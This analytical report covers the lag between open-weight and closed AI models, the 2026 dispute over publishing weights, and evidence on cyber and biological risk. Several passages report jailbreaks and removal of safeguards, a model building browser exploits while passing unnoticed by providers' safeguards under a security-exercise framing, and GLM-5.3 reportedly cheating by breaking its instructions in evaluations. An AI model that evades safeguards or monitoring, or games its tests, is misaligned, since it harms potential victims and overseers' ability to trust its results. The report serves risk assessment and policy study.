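The size of the early lag also depends on the measure. On the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, Meta's Llama 2-70B scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, and no open-weight model closed that gap until Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, Llama 2-70B scores 113.1 and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 112.9. By that measure, Meta caught up with that version within weeks, so there was no long early lag for later eras to improve on.

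Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have limits. Kimi K3 did better than Claude Fable 5 on their agentic tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic has built around it.

### The lag on cyber tasks

In any one field, open models can trail closed ones by more or less than a general index shows. Computer security has had the most attention, because defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to prepare.

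In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public analysis of the lag between open and closed models. It covers two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and two kinds of test. One kind is a set of 70 narrow tasks that each call for a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a code. The tasks have four levels of difficulty, ranging from those suited to technically minded beginners to those for people with more than ten years' experience, and AISI gave each model five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as the best models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

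In a cyber range, a model must plan and carry out a whole attack on a simulated network by itself. One range has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models at cyber tasks even when it was new.

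AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A model might also stall on a range because it can't solve a particular security problem or because it loses track of a long plan, and the results don't show which. But most serious attacks involve many steps, so the longer lag on the ranges may be more relevant.

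AISI did little to adapt its set-up to the open-weight models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. It also gave every model the same number of tokens rather than the same amount of money. At advertised prices, a full attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The price of one Opus attempt would therefore buy about 70 with the DeepSeek model, though repeated attempts help only with steps the model can sometimes manage.

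CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, though well behind the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on its cyber index in October 2026. Epoch AI and AISI used different tasks, so this figure doesn't show that the lag has grown since AISI's tests. The same page reports a lag of about seven months on a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, which few developers are likely to have trained for.

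The main estimates since October 2025 are as follows:

| Source | Published | What the lag covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4, or 6 by the strict rule |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 |
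| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks and ranges | 4–7 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Agentic tests | 4.8–6 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber index | 6–7 |

The estimates fall between four and seven months, except for the first, which is shorter, and the private-test estimate, which is longer. Six months is a reasonable single figure for general ability, with a few more months added for work unlike anything in the public benchmarks.

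### Models that nobody outside can test

All these estimates count from the day a closed model is released, but its developer may have had it for a long time by then. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also suppose, for the sake of argument, that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the company released Fable.

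The delay between training and release was longer for GPT-4 than for the more recent closed model. This suggests that the lag hasn't shrunk merely because closed developers now spend longer on safety testing, giving their rivals time to catch up, though two examples are too few to be sure. The delays also show how much the lag depends on whether it is measured from training or release dates. Adding 114 days to a lag of five months makes it almost nine months. Open developers also wait between training and release, so their delay would have to be subtracted from that total.

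Epoch AI says its estimate may also be too low because it leaves out unreleased models. It can score a model only if enough public benchmark results exist, and closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models because of safety, cost or competition. The omission doesn't matter to customers, who can't buy an unreleased model, but it does matter when comparing what the developers themselves can do, since a company can use a private model for its own research.

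### The gap after Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Epoch AI scored it 174 on the ECI, five points above the previous record.

GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 in Epoch AI's mid-2026 table, 21 points behind Fable 5.2. The lag was just under a year, because Gemini 3 Pro had passed GLM-5.2's level the previous November. But GLM-5.2 came out in June and was no longer the best open-weight model, because Moonshot had since released Kimi K3 and Z.ai had released GLM-5.3.

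Another index gives a rough idea of where K3 belongs. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 scored 51, K3 scored 57 and Claude Fable 5 scored 60, so K3 was two-thirds of the way from GLM-5.2 to Fable 5. Fable 5 scores 161.0 on the ECI. The same position on that scale would be:

152.7 + ⅔ × (161.0 − 152.7) ≈ 158

Closed models reached that level around April 2026. On this estimate, open-weight models were about 16 points and six to seven months behind when Anthropic released Fable 5.2. The two indexes use different tests, so K3's real ECI score could easily be a few points higher or lower.

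If the estimate is roughly right, the score gap had doubled since the first half of the year, while the lag was close to Epoch AI's strict figure of six months. An open developer that stays six months behind falls further behind in points when closed models improve faster. The best closed score rose by almost 21 points in the year to November 2026, compared with the earlier trend of 14. Whether open-weight models appear to be losing ground therefore depends on whether the gap is measured in points or in months.

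### What sets the gap

There are several explanations for why open-weight models stay a few months behind, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | What holds open developers back | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | They can't afford as much training | The lag grows when closed developers' advantage in computing grows |
| Shared methods | They need time to work out each new technique | The lag is long after a breakthrough and then shrinks |
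| Distillation | They need a stronger model's answers to train on | The lag grows when closed developers restrict access to their models |
| Training tasks | They wait until specialist suppliers lower their prices | The lag is short for coding and longer for work such as law or accounting |

The case for computing power starts from the fact that closed developers spend far more on training. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly seven times as many as DeepSeek V4-Pro. The two have almost the same score in the mid-2026 table, but the DeepSeek model came out eight and a half months later. On this explanation DeepSeek had to wait until better training methods made up for its smaller budget. If computing power were all that mattered, the wait in years would be:

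lag = log(ratio of computing power) ÷ log(yearly improvement in efficiency)

If methods improve enough each year to get the same result from a third of the computing, a sevenfold disadvantage in computing would cause a lag of about 21 months. To produce the actual lag of eight and a half months, efficiency would have to improve about 15-fold a year. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5 could be wrong by a factor of 30, so this is only an illustration. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4 six and a half months after Grok 4's release, with an estimated 86 times less computing. Even if the Grok 4 figure is 30 times too high, xAI used nearly three times as much computing as Moonshot. Computing power probably matters, but open developers have been catching up faster than it alone would suggest.

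Cloutier and colleagues favour the explanation that a closed developer makes a breakthrough and moves ahead, and the others then work out what it did and copy it. Catching up costs less than leading because the followers already know that the idea works and don't pay for the leader's failed experiments. This fits the history of o1-preview, which opened a gap on every set of tests, though the date it closed differs between them. The explanation also implies that the lag could lengthen suddenly. In April 2026, AISI saw unusually large jumps in cyber ability in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it says it can't predict from its results whether open developers will match them as quickly as they matched earlier models.

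Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek made its version of Llama this way, using answers from R1. A developer can also distill a closed model by sending it many questions and training on the replies. The weaker model learns from these worked examples, so its developer doesn't have to discover how the stronger model came to produce them.

If open models catch up mainly through distillation, which means training on a closed model's answers, the lag should start when the closed model is released rather than when its training ends, because outsiders can't collect its answers before then. A closed developer could then lengthen the lag by hiding its model's reasoning, blocking suspicious customers or delaying the release. Those measures would make little difference if open developers mostly discover techniques for themselves. Comparing the lags for closed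 models released soon after training with the lags for those released much later would help to distinguish the two explanations, but developers rarely say when they finished training.

Lambert thinks people focus too much on distillation. Much recent training happens in what developers call environments, where a model attempts a task, such as fixing a program, and software checks the result. Leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and developers a little way behind, often Chinese ones, buy them later at a steep discount. Lambert expects the later buyers to keep up on any benchmark that somebody can build a similar environment for, but to struggle with specialised work in fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where the data is more private and there are few good tests.

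The difference between results on public and private benchmarks fits Lambert's explanation well, since developers can build practice tasks that resemble a public test much more easily than a secret one. Distillation could also explain it, if developers mostly ask the stronger model questions like those in public benchmarks. A shortage of computing power doesn't explain it, because that should hold a model back on both kinds of test.

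These explanations can all be partly true, and a developer short of one resource may make up for it with another. Kimi K3 is a useful case because Moonshot trained a far larger model than most open developers have attempted, probably using more than 10²⁵ operations. By the rough estimate above, open models still lagged by about six months in November, after its release. If open developers keep increasing their computing power and the lag stays the same, a shortage of computing power is unlikely to be the main cause, unless closed developers have been increasing theirs just as fast.

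## The arguments over publishing the weights of capable models

Open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly six months, so people worried about what the best closed models can do have little time before similar models are free to download. The launch of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 turned this worry into a political dispute. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*, reported growing speculation that the Trump administration would restrict open models. On 24 July the chipmaker Nvidia and 24 other organisations published an open letter urging the administration not to.

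The main disagreement is about who has to prove what before a capable model's weights are published. Some people think developers should be free to publish unless someone shows that a model does serious harm. Others want developers to hold back models with dangerous capabilities, or to decide about each model as evidence comes in. Almost everyone involved wants harmless models to stay downloadable, and the letter's signatories admit that published weights carry "real and distinct risks".

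### Publish

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter in his first post on X, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune. Huang resigned from the company on 12 November, according to Stanciuc's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (2026).

Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) notes that open-source software now supports most of the internet, although many people in the 1980s believed that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. The signatories expect something similar from AI. With published models, start-ups, universities and public institutions don't have to train their own or pay for the most advanced model when a cheaper one would do. Developers and cloud companies also have to compete harder for customers.

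The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI that attackers use. They also deny that closed models are safe by default. They say that closed models can be hacked or misused and can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that a country relying on a few of them is vulnerable if any one fails. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* similarly argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce.

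Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) argues that "good intentions are not a governance system", while accepting that many leaders of the top AI companies are thoughtful people with difficult problems to solve.

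Published weights limit these companies' power but don't remove it. A developer can still keep its next model closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3.7-Max, and people who rely on the older one then fall behind.

Independent researchers and businesses both have a stake in open models. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, says that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) predicts that open models will cost businesses less over the long term than continual payments to a closed provider. A model that runs on a local device also responds without contacting a data centre, which matters for uses such as search-and-rescue drones.

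The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) argues for open models on behalf of countries other than the United States and China. Their defence and intelligence agencies can inspect an open model, retrain it and run it on secure machines without relying on an outside supplier. Ukraine is adapting Google's open-weight Gemma into a national language model. Its acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, writes in the foreword that sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box".

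The institute acknowledges that this independence is limited because a few companies and countries still control the chips and cloud services. A government that adopts a Chinese model through Huawei's cloud may only have changed whom it depends on. The institute also warns against assuming that open models share all the security benefits of open-source software, whose code engineers can audit line by line.

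### Hold back models with dangerous capabilities

Three days after the letter appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting to ban open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company to refuse to sign it.

In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei mainly fears that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. That danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, and the worst case may be a model that a government trains in secret for its army.

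Published weights matter more for Amodei's second fear, which is that people will use capable models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But a developer that discovers a problem after release has far fewer options if the weights are public:

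| What the developer may want to do | Closed model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for misuse | Screen requests automatically | Not possible on other people's machines |
| Stop a particular user | Close the account | Not possible |
| Improve the safeguards | Update the model for everyone | Publish a new version, while old copies remain |
| Withdraw the model | Switch it off | Not possible |

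Users can also get around a downloaded model's safeguards by training it further or by jailbreaking it, which means finding prompts that bypass those safeguards (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Jailbreaking works on closed models too, but their developers can respond when they notice it.

Nvidia and its co-signatories don't dispute that developers lose control of a model once its weights are published. Many supporters of open weights consider this an advantage, because no company can then decide who uses the model. The dispute is over its implications. If protections are introduced only after harm has been demonstrated, thousands of people will already have the weights.

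Some invented figures show why this makes testing before release more valuable. Suppose that publishing a model would bring benefits of $10 million a week, and that two weeks of testing has a 1% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise cause $5 billion of damage:

cost of waiting = 2 × $10 million = $20 million

expected damage avoided = 1% × $5 billion = $50 million

The developer should wait. Waiting would prevent much less damage if the model were closed, because the developer could release it immediately and switch it off when the fault appeared. Waiting would also prevent little damage if people could already do most of it with another model. If they could do nine-tenths of it, two weeks of testing would prevent only $5 million of damage on average, and the developer should publish immediately.

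*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), with Seger as lead author, made an early case for withholding some models. It grants that open-sourcing has brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI, including outside oversight, faster progress and less centralised control. But it argues that some models likely to arrive in the near future might pose risks extreme enough to outweigh those benefits, and that developers shouldn't publish such models, at least at first. This is compatible with Seger's later remarks about concentrated power, since someone can think that decentralised control is the best reason to publish models and still think that a few are too dangerous to publish.

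Amodei agrees with much of the July letter but doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while preparing a defence would take years even if everything went well.

Amodei therefore wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, could be exempt. The statement doesn't specify what should happen to a model that fails, or how bad a result would justify withholding the weights, so a developer can't tell how often the policy would stop it from publishing. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but warns that restrictions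 may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers.

### Decide case by case

Thinking Machines, an American company led by Mira Murati, published the weights of its first model, Inkling, in mid-July 2026. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published at the end of that month, the company explained how it makes decisions about publishing weights. It considers open models good for safety as well as for customers, because outsiders can inspect and revise the choices that went into training them, but it also thinks publishing weights indiscriminately is unsafe.

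Before a release, the company considers whether the model is safe and whether what it calls the ecosystem is ready. The model's safety depends on which harmful tasks it can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens if someone removes its guardrails. The ecosystem's readiness depends on whether organisations can patch their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and on whether researchers have developed ways to use AI for defence. As these defences improve, a model that was too dangerous to publish may become acceptable to release unchanged.

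Defenders need to work with capable models to prepare for them, but anyone given access could also misuse them. Thinking Machines proposes staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step, with checks between steps. The developer might first offer a monitored API, let customers adapt the model on the developer's own machines, or give access to vetted defenders. At each step, it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. The company adds that developers have to move through the steps quickly enough for what defenders learn to stay relevant.

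Inkling wasn't among the most capable models, so Thinking Machines asked mainly about its marginal risk, the harm that publishing it would add to what people could already do with existing open-weight models. The company investigated this in three ways:

- Its own staff tested what the model knew about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether it could put that knowledge to use. They also tried other harmful requests, including some that combined text, images and sound, and compared its responses with those to similar but harmless requests.
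- Four outside organisations had early access. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.
- A fine-tuning study, in which testers trained the model further, explored the worst it could do in the hands of someone who wanted to misuse it.

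The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, could make existing dangers easier to exploit.

If a model is compared only with those already available, one careless release of a dangerous model lets every other developer publish an equally dangerous one and truthfully say that it adds little. A series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, could also pass every comparison while the total danger grew. Thinking Machines recognises part of the problem when it calls a finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". Its question about the ecosystem also helps, because the answer depends on how well people can defend themselves and not on what other developers have done.

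Z.ai tried a brief staged release in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to get better at finding security flaws. It said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, and Z.ai offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for bugs. The company argued that a world with open attack surfaces also needs an "open shield", but acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

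*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence. It contrasts the earlier, temporary barrier with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security exploits.

The two-week delay gave some defenders a head start, but two weeks is a short time for software maintainers to write patches, and even shorter for everyone who uses the software to install them. The delay was less useful as a test of whether to publish, because Z.ai announced its length before it had the results. Under Thinking Machines' approach, the evidence should determine when the next stage begins.

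Like Thinking Machines, Amodei wants tests to guide decisions, so in practice they differ mainly over who decides. Thinking Machines describes how a developer can make responsible choices about its own models, while Amodei wants tests that no developer can skip. A careful company might reach the same decision under either system, but voluntary assessment does not constrain a company that doesn't want to find a problem.

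### Commercial interests

All the companies in this dispute have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or runs models. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that Nvidia benefits when this work is spread among many organisations that aren't strong enough to develop their own chips. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models and data. The other early signatories of the open-weights letter include server makers, cloud companies and venture funds, and none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, according to James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

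Anthropic sells access to closed models, which free alternatives could undercut, and it was preparing for a stock-market listing when Amodei published the statement. Axios notes that closed developers stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open-weight models. Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, say this could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. Amodei's other proposals affect companies on the opposite side. Keeping powerful chips out of China, for example, would limit Nvidia's market.

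Thinking Machines doesn't try to make money from Inkling directly. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's revenue comes from Tinker, a tool for customising models, so it gains when customers have good open-weight models to customise. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company also has a partnership with Nvidia. Z.ai has an interest in attracting attention to its models, and it can do so by announcing that a model is too good at hacking to publish immediately.

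OpenAI and Google both depend on closed models, yet they signed the letter within days, leaving Anthropic as the only leading developer that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). A later copy of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signatories by 3 August. OpenAI had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models the same week the letter came out, and its president, Greg Brockman, warned about models with advanced cyber skills after Z.ai's announcement. These warnings are compatible with signing the letter, because it opposes "premature" restrictions but does not define the term.

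A company's admissions are more credible when they go against its interests, though those interests don't show whether its argument is right. For example, Nvidia signed the statement that developers can't control published weights. Amodei said that banning Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but wouldn't address the risk of attacks.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement would disappear if people knew how much harm a release adds. Supporters of publication tend to assume that attackers have other tools, so withholding one model changes little. Supporters of restraint expect some models to give people abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. The added harm also depends on what the release is compared with. A new model may add little to what existing open-weight models can do but a great deal to what a person could do with a search engine. A closed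 model with similar abilities may be a poor substitute if its developer screens requests and bans attackers.

It is also uncertain whether safeguards can last after someone downloads a model, since people can often remove them at present. Thinking Machines is interested in reducing dangerous knowledge by selecting the training data or by further training, though it calls this an active research question. Amodei mentions promising research on training models in separate modules. If such methods survived determined attempts to undo them, a developer could publish a model's useful abilities without the dangerous ones, and being unable to recall the weights would matter much less.

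Whether defenders gain as much as attackers may depend on the field. A software company can use a model to find a flaw and distribute a patch, although its customers still have to install it. Making and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. Closed models can also hold defenders back. Brookings gives the example of Hugging Face, which used an open-weight model to investigate a break-in because the closed ones refused much of the work. In October 2026, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, Lambert reopened the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Lambert's best guess was that the disclosures had brought more people and resources into patching the internet, which would take a long time.

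It is also unclear how much one country's restraint would achieve. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that if the United States abandoned open-weight models, Chinese ones would still spread, because they are often cheaper than closed models and customers can modify them. Hedlin wants American developers to build safer open-weight models and share their methods. The two countries might also find it easier to agree on standards if both had advanced open-weight models to regulate.

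Amodei accepts that testing would have to include China to be effective, and thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too. Restraint by one country could still delay the release of a model with a dangerous capability if that country's developers would otherwise be the first to publish one. Most of the leading open-weight models are now Chinese, so restraint by Z.ai or Moonshot would probably cause a longer delay than restraint by an American developer.

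## Evidence on whether published weights add to harm

Showing that an open-weight model can help with a cyberattack isn't enough to show that publishing it did any harm, because the attacker might have managed just as well without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of a release:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
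2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open-weight models add.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In the fourth step, an assessor can compare against the world as it is or against the same model offered only through an API. If they choose the second, they also have to check how well the closed model's safeguards work.

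Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. The study on biological weapons, for example, didn't assess the existing risk or give evidence of added risk. The studies' conclusions could still be right, but the analysis didn't establish them. Several of the paper's contributors worked for organisations that promote or publish open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. But using the same test, they found considerable added risk from image generators that people adapt to make sexual pictures of real people without consent.

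The table gives their analysis of one kind of cyber risk, finding software flaws automatically, and what they wrote more briefly about biology.

| Step | Cyberattack | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Individuals, small groups or states use a model to find flaws in software | Someone uses a model to help produce a dangerous pathogen |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools for finding flaws | Accurate information about dangerous pathogens is already online |
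| Existing defences | Layered security, patches, rewards for people who report flaws | Possibly strongest at later stages, after someone has the information |
| Added risk in early 2024 | Low, with no known successful use by attackers | No significant increase over internet access in two studies |

The low rating for cyber risk assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that more capable models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Models have improved enormously since then, so the rating needs fresh evidence. But according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare open-weight models with existing tools and closed models.

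### Cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) makes that comparison. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. It tested the closed American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what they could do. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack. The other is a set of difficult security puzzles.

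| Model | ExploitBench | Security puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

Without safeguards, any of these closed models would have been more useful to an attacker than GLM-5.2. But ordinary customers get closed models with the safeguards on, so the risk GLM-5.2 adds depends heavily on which requests each model refuses.

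CAISI tested refusals with 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. It never refused any of ten longer tasks that involved building an attack but stated the intent less obviously. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, got a similar result. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the test.

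Not all closed models are so well protected. The Next Web also reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GLM-5.2 therefore adds a good deal for an attacker whose only alternative is Opus 4.7, but possibly much less for one who can jailbreak Grok. Grok may not stay this easy to jailbreak, because xAI can repair its safeguards. When a model's weights are published, people can remove safeguards added after training for a few thousand dollars of computing, according to an estimate by the US House Committee on Homeland Security.

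GLM-5.2 was only briefly the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, according to CAISI, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, so the improvement came from further training. A test on release day can therefore understate what people will eventually do with the weights, though few attackers have Z.ai's money or expertise.

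In September, Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It concludes that GLM-5.3 can build complete, working attacks on software by itself, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. In simulated tests, simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

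Blanco's (2026) Spanish-language account of the analysis, *GLM-5.3*, lists 50 successes in 410 attempts for the GLM-5.3 model and 56 successes for Mythos Preview. If both models had 410 attempts, their success rates were about 12% and 14%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Anthropic sells the closed models that did better on safeguards, which is a good reason for others to repeat that test. The finding about ability has better support, since CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. Fasano and colleagues concede that defenders can benefit from it.

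A test by the security company Irregular gives some reason for caution about high scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model succeeded at multi-stage attacks but broke its instructions in separate evaluations. A criminal wouldn't mind a model that breaks rules, but a shortcut that works on a test may be useless against a real network.

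In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. The added risk therefore comes mainly from who can use these abilities without supervision. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that attackers can now run long, complicated tasks where no provider can see them, while many defenders can't get Mythos at all. Saxe also expects an underground market to emerge for hosting open-weight models for criminals. Publishing weights could add to harm in this way even if every open-weight model were weaker than the best closed one.

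### Attacks built from Firefox's own security fixes

Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on versions of the Firefox browser that people were using at the time. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox security fixes before the fixes reach users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user only had to load a web page for an attacker to read files on the user's computer.

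The researchers allowed up to 48 hours for an attack, and the fastest attempt took 12. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but they spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work altogether, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. They meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, and few such hackers have $100,000 to spend on preparation. A real attacker wouldn't need all of it, since some of the money went on making the experiment safe and realistic. A first attack would probably cost something between the two figures.

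The researchers spent about the same on Chrome and failed. Their attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also depended on a separate, undisclosed flaw. They reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so the same approach should now be harder.

No provider's safeguards interrupted the work, including Z.ai's own. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, but say their actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's. Kapoor and colleagues raised this difficulty about monitoring closed models. Security staff routinely look for flaws, so a provider that watches every request may still not be able to tell who is planning an attack.

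A closed model had already shown a similar ability. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. This result doesn't show that Mythos Preview is worse than GLM-5.3, because Epoch AI counted a success for each Firefox version, and one version can contain many fixes to choose from. Anthropic's publicly available models could also build some attacks with their safeguards turned off. GLM-5.3 gave this ability to people whom Anthropic wouldn't have approved to use Mythos Preview, and who might not have got past the safeguards on its other models.

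Defenders have made good use of closed models too. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes a sudden improvement in finding flaws to more capable models and better ways of directing them. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Firefox's existing layers of defence had also blocked many of the model's attempted attacks.

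Mozilla didn't need published weights for this, but it needed Anthropic's permission. Smaller projects may not get that permission, and for them an open-weight model could be the best one available. Finding more flaws also leads to more published fixes, and each fix might help an attacker until users install it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome both update weekly, but the researchers needed less than two days to build an attack. They don't say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

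### What the tests show about biology

The evidence on biology is much more limited. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A detailed but wrong answer would therefore have counted as a safeguard failure, even though it might have hindered an attacker.

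According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons, and was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in ability. This is good evidence that GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards than some closed models. The results don't show whether its answers would help someone make a weapon, because that person would also need materials, equipment and practical skill.

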